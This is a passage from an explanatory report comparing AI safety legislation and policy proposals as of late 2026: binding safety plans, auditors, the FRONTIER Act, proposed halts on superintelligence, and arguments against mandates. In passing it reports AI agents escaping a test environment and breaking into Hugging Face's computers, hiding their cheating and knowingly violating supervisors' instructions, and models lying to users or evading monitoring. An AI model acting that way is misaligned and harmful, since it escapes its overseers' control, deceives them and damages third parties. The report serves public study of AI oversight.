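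The Code requires more than the American state laws do. A signatory must define tiers of risk in advance and say which ones it will accept. If a model falls outside the accepted tiers, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw it, add safeguards, and assess it again. A European plan must therefore contain something like a pass mark, which the company itself proposes.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
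|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general, after a suspected breach | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Independent auditor, yearly | Within the $1–3 million range of the state laws |
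| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | AI Office, with outside evaluators under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum is €300 million, about a hundred times the highest American figure.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would turn the state model into federal law and add a check on the quality of the plans. Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, said that an incident reported that week, in which an AI system broke out of its developer's test environment, "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

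The bill sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending, and each tier carries the duties of the ones below it. Anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, must also write and follow a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit, and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Very large developers, whose threshold is $10 billion, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO) that the Under Secretary has licensed.

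The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require plans with contents similar to those California requires. But it would also have the Under Secretary issue minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days and review them every year. None of the state laws described above has an equivalent, and a demanding Under Secretary could use this power to rule out the vaguest plans.

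An auditor checks whether the company followed its plan, and reports any material deviations along with the company's explanation for them. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. An IVO assesses whether the plan itself is good enough, along with the company's governance and safeguards. It must report at least every six months, and it sends the report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't soften it first. The assessment covers internal use as well as release.

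The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to be adequately safe, unless the IVO had already identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This gives the IVO a real incentive to look hard for problems, but also to write down every conceivable doubt, and the few serious deficiencies could be hard to find in a report that lists 200.

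The definition of "good enough" is the weakest part of the design. The bill defines an acceptable level of mitigation as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. To use invented figures again, a model that should produce $200 billion of benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, has an expected cost of $100 billion and passes. A model with ten times the benefits could pass with ten times the risk. Since AGI would presumably promise larger benefits than earlier models, the test would tolerate the most danger from the systems that supporters of regulation fear most. An IVO could apply the definition more cautiously, but a developer would be entitled to object.

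A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. Critical incidents include theft of the weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Large developers also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

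Fines for breaking these rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. That is about 22% of daily revenue for a company that only just qualifies for the top tier by revenue, which would make about $4.6 million a day, but less than 1% for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

The government could stop a model only in an emergency. Under the July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend development, release or internal use, first by a provisional order that expires after 45 days and then by a final order that lasts 90 days. Renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.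 A developer that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

Unlike approval regulation, the bill puts the burden of proof on the government. The developer can proceed unless the Secretary finds a present or impending catastrophe, and even then the restriction expires unless someone renews it. Fathom, which otherwise praised the bill, asked that the government have the power to make companies close known gaps before disaster is imminent.

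### The November revision

Much of the criticism in July concerned other matters. The bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, a clause its sponsors aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this clause and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. Such a channel matters a good deal for a law built on plans, because employees are often the only people who know that a company has departed from its plan. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions compared with the sponsors' June draft.

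On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive, and that the full text had still not been published ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the other changes are wider incident reporting and new disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Hashim and colleagues note that Obernolte had not joined the revised version by 4 December.

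It looks unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in January. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the original bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a combined bill.

### Anthropic's draft

News emerged in October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill, the AEGIS Act. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer periodically. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on what they found.

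This resembles the FRONTIER Act and uses the same numerical thresholds. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and that the draft forbids every other agency or official from suspending one. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary acts first and the court reviews the order afterwards.

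In June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, with no AI safety statute to govern the decision. Involving a judge would protect companies from that kind of order, and their critics from a politically motivated decision to leave a favoured company alone. But it would also delay urgent action. An agency that learned a model was copying itself to outside servers would first have to prepare a case, and the judge would then have to weigh technical evidence that specialists dispute.

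The draft also covers fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act. As reported, it covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. The Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as unsupervised conduct that would amount to murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The outline Amodei published six weeks later would require considerably more than this draft, including evaluators inside companies and risk assessments before training.

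Both bills depend heavily on the word "imminent". If an evaluator concluded that a model had a 5% chance, over the next two years, of helping somebody kill thousands of people, few people would call that risk acceptable. But it isn't obviously imminent, and the FRONTIER Act's definition ("present or impending") doesn't settle the question. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents disclosed so far had caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage, so both powers might have been unavailable in all of them.

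### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has taken up several of these ideas without a statute. On 29 September 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Its task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do this and to form internal safety teams (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditor deadline.

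The Accord could produce audits sooner than any of the laws, since Illinois won't require them until 2028. But a company that misses the Accord's deadline breaks no law, and an auditor who finds a serious failure has no licensing body to report it to. The administration can still pressure companies to keep their voluntary commitments, since it forced one company to withdraw its models in June. But that pressure depends on who holds office and whom they favour, and a rival company or a member of the public can't invoke it in court.

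### Whether developers keep their promises

The best data on compliance come from an earlier set of voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

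The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero. The study therefore measures how well outsiders could check the promises more than how well companies kept them. That is still useful for judging SB 53, under which outsiders mostly see what the company publishes. The commitments in the study were also general, shared by the companies, and carried no penalties. There is little evidence yet on whether a company behaves differently when it can be fined for departing from its own plan, because the oldest of the state laws has been in force for less than a year.

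California's lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually supply some evidence. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in, when OpenAI's agents got into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports the state's allegation, not yet proven, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Adequacy is a broader question than whether a developer followed its framework, because a company can follow a poor plan and still be careless. If the court decides the case on adequacy, the outcome will provide more evidence about the value of liability than about the value of binding plans.

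Auditors may find that nobody recorded the reasons for a developer's decisions, a problem accountants have met before. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time and independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act begins too late. An auditor who arrives in December can check a release decision from March only if somebody wrote down the reasons in March. The bill makes developers keep the audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. It also gives auditors access to records, but that doesn't help much if the important discussions were never written down.

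### The problem of the weak plan

Critics of this approach say that a company can comply by promising very little. Alder's developer could replace the limit of 5 in 500 with a promise not to release a model that, in its judgement, gives attackers significant help. After seeing 30 successes, it could judge the help insignificant and release the model without breaking its plan.

The company could also keep the number in its plan and change it later. Under SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that makes a material change to its plan has 30 days to publish a justification. The company could therefore raise the limit to 40, release Alder the same day, and justify the change weeks later. Companies with exact, demanding plans are also the most exposed to penalties, because breaches of those plans are the easiest to prove. A general counsel might reasonably advise taking the numbers out,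 so making plans binding could leave them weaker than they were when they were voluntary.

Supporters reply that journalists, customers and rival companies can compare published plans, and no developer wants to have the worst one. This publicity probably has some effect on a handful of companies that all compete for the same engineers. It has less effect on customers, who choose models for price and performance, and redactions make the plans harder to compare. Supporters also argue that plans tend to converge. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require developers to explain how they incorporate the industry's accepted practices, so if four companies publish a numerical limit, the fifth will have to explain why it doesn't. That works once good practice exists, but it could equally lead every company to adopt the same lax limit.

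The stronger reply is to have someone other than the company judge the plan. California's law doesn't provide for this, and the Illinois audit checks only compliance, so a company could pass by following a weak plan. The EU gives the AI Office the unredacted plan and requires limits on risk to be set in advance, while the FRONTIER Act relies on minimum requirements and IVOs. The simple form of the objection therefore fails against these two.

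But an outside judge needs a way to recognise a bad plan. Inspectors can do this with the hazard plans that seafood processors write because scientists already know which temperatures kill which bacteria. An IVO assessing Alder would have no comparable knowledge to rely on, and neither would a licensing agency. The IVO's task would be easier in one respect, because it could compare a developer with its competitors and point out what is missing without having to certify that the model is safe.

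When the IVO can't tell, though, the developer can continue, whereas an approval rule would keep the model off the market. If a risk appears gradually, through small incidents that companies report and learn from, a system of plans can improve over time and has a good chance of working before most of the harm is done. It offers much less protection against an AI system whose first serious failure can't be corrected.

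## The case for halting AGI development until its safety can be shown

Supporters of a halt believe that people may not get a chance to correct the first serious failure of a superhuman AI system, and that nobody knows how to show beforehand that such a system is safe. They conclude that the only acceptable procedure today is a legal ban on building one, which governments could lift once somebody can show that it would be safe.

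Most of their proposals target artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They would also stop many AGI projects, because an AGI that could do AI research might build a superintelligence within months or a few years.

### The premises and who rejects them

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI set out the argument in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think humanity could probably survive the misuse of powerful AI, or the wars and unemployment it might cause. But if an AI system permanently disempowered people, nobody could repair the mistake.

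Some advocates of a halt consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI outperformed humans at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance lower, but even 3% would be far above the risk of a fatal accident that anyone tolerates from a power station.

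In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Other opponents accept that AI could do great damage but expect defences to keep up, as they have with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may have capable AI before anyone has secured every critical computer system, and that some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. Supporters of binding safety plans also assume that mistakes can be corrected.

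The claim that nobody can show safety rests on how developers make these systems. They don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can confidently predict how a trained model will act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues cite failures at what should be easier problems: users still talk models out of their safeguards, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a more recent example. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). These failures don't prove that no method could work, but the case for a halt depends only on the claim that none works yet.

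Many supporters of government approval would accept that claim but disagree about what follows from it, because they expect regulators and developers to work out the missing methods while models improve. Some developers expect AI to do much of that work. Other opponents accept both premises but reject a halt because they doubt that every country would observe it.

### Aguirre's licences

The physicist Anthony Aguirre works with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not follow or direct what the company did. Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, roughly that a control system needs as many adjustments as the thing it controls has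 ways to vary. He concedes that the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics, and that a system built by quite different methods might be provably safe. The law is stronger evidence that people could not steer a system in detail than that they could not confine it to a few permitted actions.

For systems short of superintelligence, the essay proposes tiered licences based on how many of three properties a system is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence at the level of human experts. Developers could train a system strong in one property without permission, but would have to register a system strong in two. Aguirre defines full AGI as a system strong in all three, and a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety and security plan before training began. Countries would prohibit any system above a cap of 10^27 FLOP for training, or 10^20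 operations per second when running, until they agreed internationally to lift the cap.

The most demanding requirement is a guarantee of safety, security and control. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability for some event, with a reason to believe that figure. Aircraft makers already produce such figures. Suppose a regulator required the chance of Alder disabling its off switch to be below one in a million per task. If Alder left the switch alone in 500 test runs, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance was below about 0.6%. The developer would need about three million such runs, under conditions that matched real use. Aguirre therefore puts more hope in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a given property, such as that a human can always shut it down. In 2025 engineers could do this for fairly short programs and simple properties,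 but not for a frontier model.

If developers must provide such a guarantee before development and none can, the licence amounts to a ban until one can. But the essay is inconsistent about when the guarantee is due. The main text requires it before development at the top tier, while an appendix lets a developer train an AGI under an approved plan and requires the guarantee only before deployment. The appendix version could leave a company with a finished AGI that it may not release, as happened to Alder's developer after the failed tests. Aguirre warns elsewhere in the essay that building systems first and judging their safety afterwards is "a dangerous road", so the main text is probably closer to what he intends.

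Since licensing would take years to set up, the essay also proposes strict liability for AGI in the meantime. A developer would pay for any harm its AGI caused, whether or not it had been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could make it controllable.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a system will meet that definition, so the treaty relies on compute limits.

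Members would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

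Alder's planned run is 300 times the limit, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 could match Alder in a little over five years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make frontier AI more capable, although Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

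They also explain why governments shouldn't wait for clearer signs of danger. Before a dangerous model exists, governments only need to control training. Once somebody has trained one, governments must also control who runs it and for what purpose, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

The draft has no expiry date, and a halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include alignment researchers having solved problems reliably for several years, agreement among experts that their methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. Scher and colleagues leave the details open. Under their voting rules, either the United States or China could veto higher limits, and so keep the halt in place despite a scientific consensus for ending it.

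### The 2025 statement and the Sanders and Casar bill

The Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement in October 2025, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a March 2026 bill from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the statement's call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and only with "strong public buy-in". The bill also quotes a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That pause could have ended without anyone learning anything, whereas the prohibition would last until its conditions were met. The condition about public support goes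 beyond safety, since voters could reject a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. The statement doesn't explain how to measure either condition.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026. According to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it would permanently ban the development and deployment of AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity. In their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would have included AGI itself. The version they introduced would allow a system that equals humans without surpassing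 them, unless it could destroy or disempower humanity.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, which it generally defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, developers would need the department's approval to deploy them. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

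Neither part of the bill quite matches the proposal to halt development until safety can be shown. The ban on superintelligence has no condition for lifting it, so even a proof of safety would not end it unless Congress changed the law. The pause lasts only until a government department is ready to begin approval regulation, whether or not anyone has learned to make AGI safe.

The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress but reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI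 Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence". He seems to have meant AI in general.

### Why a slower pace is not a halt

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging companies to develop AI capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed the same day, WLRN reports. Their agreement lends some support to the worry behind a halt, but a company that slows down still intends to build AGI and doesn't have to show first that AGI is safe. For example, Amodei's later outline for legislation includes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would end on a set date whatever researchers had found.

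Some of these executives had gone further earlier in the year. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Amodei as favouring an attempt to slow down if other countries did too, and reports that Hassabis would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused.

The proposals would treat Alder, with its planned 3 × 10^26 FLOP, very differently:

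| Proposal | What would end the restriction | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre: licences and a cap of 10^27 FLOP | Guarantees for each AGI; an international decision to lift the cap | Needs an approved plan before training, and possibly guarantees, if it counts as AGI |
| Scher and colleagues: ban above 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese agreement that conditions are safe | Forbidden |
| 2025 statement: ban on superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Allowed, unless it counts as superintelligence |
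| Sanders and Casar: permanent ban on superintelligence | Nothing, short of a new law | Allowed by this part, unless it counts as superintelligence |
| Sanders and Casar: pause from 10^25 operations | A staffed department with safety rules | Forbidden during the pause, then needs approval |
| Company heads: slower pace | No condition about safety | Allowed, perhaps later |

### Whether a halt would let the least careful developer win

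Scher and colleagues largely accept an objection to a halt by one country, which is that a careless developer will build the first superintelligence if only the careful ones stop. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a pause by both the United States and China would gain only a couple of years unless they enforced it elsewhere.

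Advocates of a halt want it to be global because developers abroad could continue during a national pause. MIRI argues that a global halt could work without every country's signature, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects outside it. How well states could check each other's compliance is disputed. Aguirre would start with an American pause on the largest training runs and have Washington warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they refused to take similar steps. The objection that developers abroad would continue applies most strongly to the Sanders and Casar bill, whose pause would bind American developers whatever other countries did. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but those might come years later.

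Supporters also say that a country that let a rival build AGI first would not be giving up a real advantage. Aguirre argues that AGI would take power from its makers instead of giving it to them. This is a good reason for a government to want everyone to stop, but it doesn't protect a country that stops if its rival disagrees and carries on, since a careless project abroad would endanger both. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

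### Whether researchers can learn safety without building

Many AI developers argue that people learn to make a technology safe by building and using it. For example, a method for catching deceptive models is hard to test on a model too weak to deceive anyone. On this view, a halt would prevent researchers from gathering the safety evidence needed to lift it.

A halt would still leave researchers plenty to study. Under the draft agreement, they could keep working with existing models, including the dozens already above the limit, and could get permission for medium-sized training runs. The agreement's technical body could also make exceptions for safety evaluations. Since developers can't yet reliably stop current models from cheating, researchers could make a good deal of progress before they needed stronger ones.

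Instead of halting, some developers would build early AGI and have it do the safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that an early AGI might not be able to solve the safety problem quickly, and a more capable one would be more dangerous to build. Before the problem was solved, people would also have to trust the AGI's work or find a way to get useful work out of a system they didn't trust. They concede that the plan might succeed if developers were much more cautious than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

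The objection is harder to answer at the end of a halt. Methods that work on today's models may fail on a superhuman one, and researchers can't be certain until somebody builds it. The single monitored project in the draft agreement would partly solve this, because without competitors it could proceed in small steps and stop after a bad result. But governments would have to approve each step before they had all the evidence. They might never lift the halt if they insisted on complete proof, and accepting less would require them to decide how much risk to allow. The proposals for government approval also leave that question open.

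## The case against mandating development procedures

Licensing agencies and treaty bodies have no agreed way to decide how much risk an AGI project may carry. Opponents of mandatory procedures think governments shouldn't make development depend on a judgement that nobody knows how to make. Some want no special rules for developers. Others object only to permits and would accept duties that leave developers free to proceed.

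### Losing the lead to people who ignore the rules

Mandatory procedures would slow only the developers who follow them. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that regulating AI research would strengthen "the worst nations on earth" because military power depends so heavily on computing. If the United States slowed its research, hostile governments would have more reason to pursue theirs. McGinnis thought no treaty could stop them, since AI research is easier to hide than a nuclear programme.

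*Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 Brookings commentary by Mohit Kaushal and Scott Nolan, applied the argument to companies. To use invented figures, suppose two teams are both two years away from a superhuman AI, and the required procedures add six months. The team that obeys finishes in 30 months, six months after the team that evades the rules. If the first such system dominates all the others, the law has helped the less scrupulous team to win.

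Both works propose that government fund safe projects instead. McGinnis wrote that officials didn't know enough to set clear requirements for a safe AI, or even to define the goal of a prize. He thought panels of computer and cognitive scientists could pick promising projects, much as the National Institutes of Health does in medicine, and that the programme could start small and grow if it worked. Kaushal and Nolan wanted voluntary safety standards and far more money, enough to make joining much more attractive to a good team than any alternative. They thought this might become a new Manhattan Project. They also suggested that an early breakthrough could be safer than a late one, because an unfriendly AI would find fewer advanced biological and nanotechnological tools to misuse.

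The worry that domestic developers would evade a mandate has weakened since then. McGinnis pictured research at institutions no richer than colleges, and Kaushal and Nolan said that regulation works best when officials can identify the companies involved, which seemed almost impossible for AI in 2015. By 2025 it was fairly easy. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten, building systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Few of these firms could skip a legally required procedure unnoticed. The high cost of development also makes the funding proposal less practical, since a modest grant would not tempt a frontier developer.

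Foreign rivals are a more serious problem for supporters of a mandate. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that technical leads disappear within months, so a country gains very little by dropping its safeguards to stay ahead. That is convincing if followers can always catch up, but less so if the first AGI could quickly build better successors, as Kaushal and Nolan feared, because a lead of a few months might then become permanent. Even then, the winner would have to control its own system, and building it faster doesn't help with that.

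### Rules that outlast the methods behind them

Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in 2026. He told 80,000 Hours that his main concern is that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the future people wanted to avoid.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That same month OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. If Newsom had signed the bill, its main threshold would have been partly out of date before the law took effect.

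Ball raised a harder case in June 2026 in *What Should Be Done*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Future models may keep learning while in use, so their weights could change every hour or differ from one user to the next. An agency that approved models one at a time would then either face an endless series of applications or accidentally forbid such systems.

Legislators can limit this damage by giving a law an expiry date. The JOLT Digest describes sunset clauses that make legislators review a measure after a test period and decide whether to extend it. That helps if Congress does the review properly, but a busy Congress could easily renew an old rule out of habit. Binding safety plans avoid most of the problem because developers can revise them.

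### Who can afford permission, and who grants it

Critics also expect procedures to favour the companies that already lead. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that compliance costs keep new firms out because a small firm can't easily absorb the fixed cost of legal review and paperwork.

A shortage of qualified assessors could have the same effect. The opinion newsletter amuse on X compares the FRONTIER Act to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A company with billions in revenue could keep an assessor on retainer, while a laboratory of 12 engineers might run out of money while waiting. But, as the newsletter acknowledges, only the very largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), so a laboratory that small wouldn't need one. The bill would also have the Government Accountability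 Office study the market for assessors every year. The newsletter proposes adding published waiting times, written reasons for each rejection, and a right to take evidence from one assessor to another.

A shortage of assessors matters more when a developer needs their approval to release a model. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a favourable IVO report before each release, so a slow assessor costs money but rarely delays a launch. The MONITOR Act does require approval before release, so the same shortage could delay every model it covers.

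Ball objects to permits partly because they would concentrate power. In June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw its best model from public use, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball complained in Hyperdimensional that nobody in or out of government knew what a developer had to show, so officials would refuse every request. Developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, so each week of waiting is expensive, and they need large-scale public use to learn which safeguards work. Ball thought it worse that only the government and a few already powerful companies would have the strongest models, and that the public couldn't see how they used them.

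The episode is good evidence against approval without published criteria, but weaker evidence against a statute that sets criteria and allows appeals. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the state will take more control of frontier AI for security reasons, and proposes dividing that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties. This would make abuse harder, though a developer might then need several bodies to agree.

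The US Constitution could require Congress to include some safeguards in a licensing law. Courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects the development of language models. If it does, a licensing law would probably need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

Ball doesn't oppose every mandate. In the draft statute *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, Ball (2025) prefers liability law to "static regulations or licensure", but the draft would also require any developer that had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish a safety framework, including the conditions under which it would stop training. The 2026 essay adds private auditors licensed by government. Certification by these auditors could be compulsory, or the government could reward it with legal protection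 and contracts. Ball's new employer would have to follow such rules, and might well find them less burdensome than permits.

### Governing uses and building defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a broader alternative in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that took decades to transform the economy because organisations are slow to change how they work. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the sender is planning an advertising campaign or a fraud, so testing the model reveals little about the harm. Defences often work better where the attack arrives, for example in email filters and web browsers. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, so that it can absorb failures and recover, than restrict who may build powerful AI. They think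 restrictions would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) objects to treating AI as a single thing to govern. It argues that AI systems have several layers, and that if lawmakers don't distinguish between them, a risk in one layer can justify oversight of every layer. ICLE adds that existing laws on deception, discrimination and unsafe products cover most harms, whether or not an algorithm caused them. The libertarian version of the argument, which Winter and Bullock call "permissionless innovation" in *Radical Optionality*, goes furthest. Under it, government would only enforce existing laws and help industry write voluntary standards.

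Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules about how models are used can burden development at least as much as rules about the models themselves, because every business that uses a model has to comply, and some will decide not to use AI.

Such rules also miss harm that starts with the developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they did so during a test OpenAI was running, and no customer had misused them. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not delay such an attack. Better defences at Hugging Face or better procedures at OpenAI might have stopped it, and a government could ask for both. The argument for relying on defences alone also assumes that no AI system will soon be able to do damage from which society can't recover. If that is true, mandatory procedures are mostly a waste of money.

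### Scherer's voluntary certificates

The lawyer Matthew Scherer wanted to encourage safety procedures without requiring them. His 2016 paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* proposed an agency that could certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones.

The agency would publish its standards on matters such as the risk of physical harm, the system's goals and the means of human control. A developer that wanted a certificate would run safety tests under the agency's rules and hand over its source code and results. The agency's staff would then run their own tests, and could limit a certificate to particular uses. A developer could also skip this process and sell its system on much worse legal terms.

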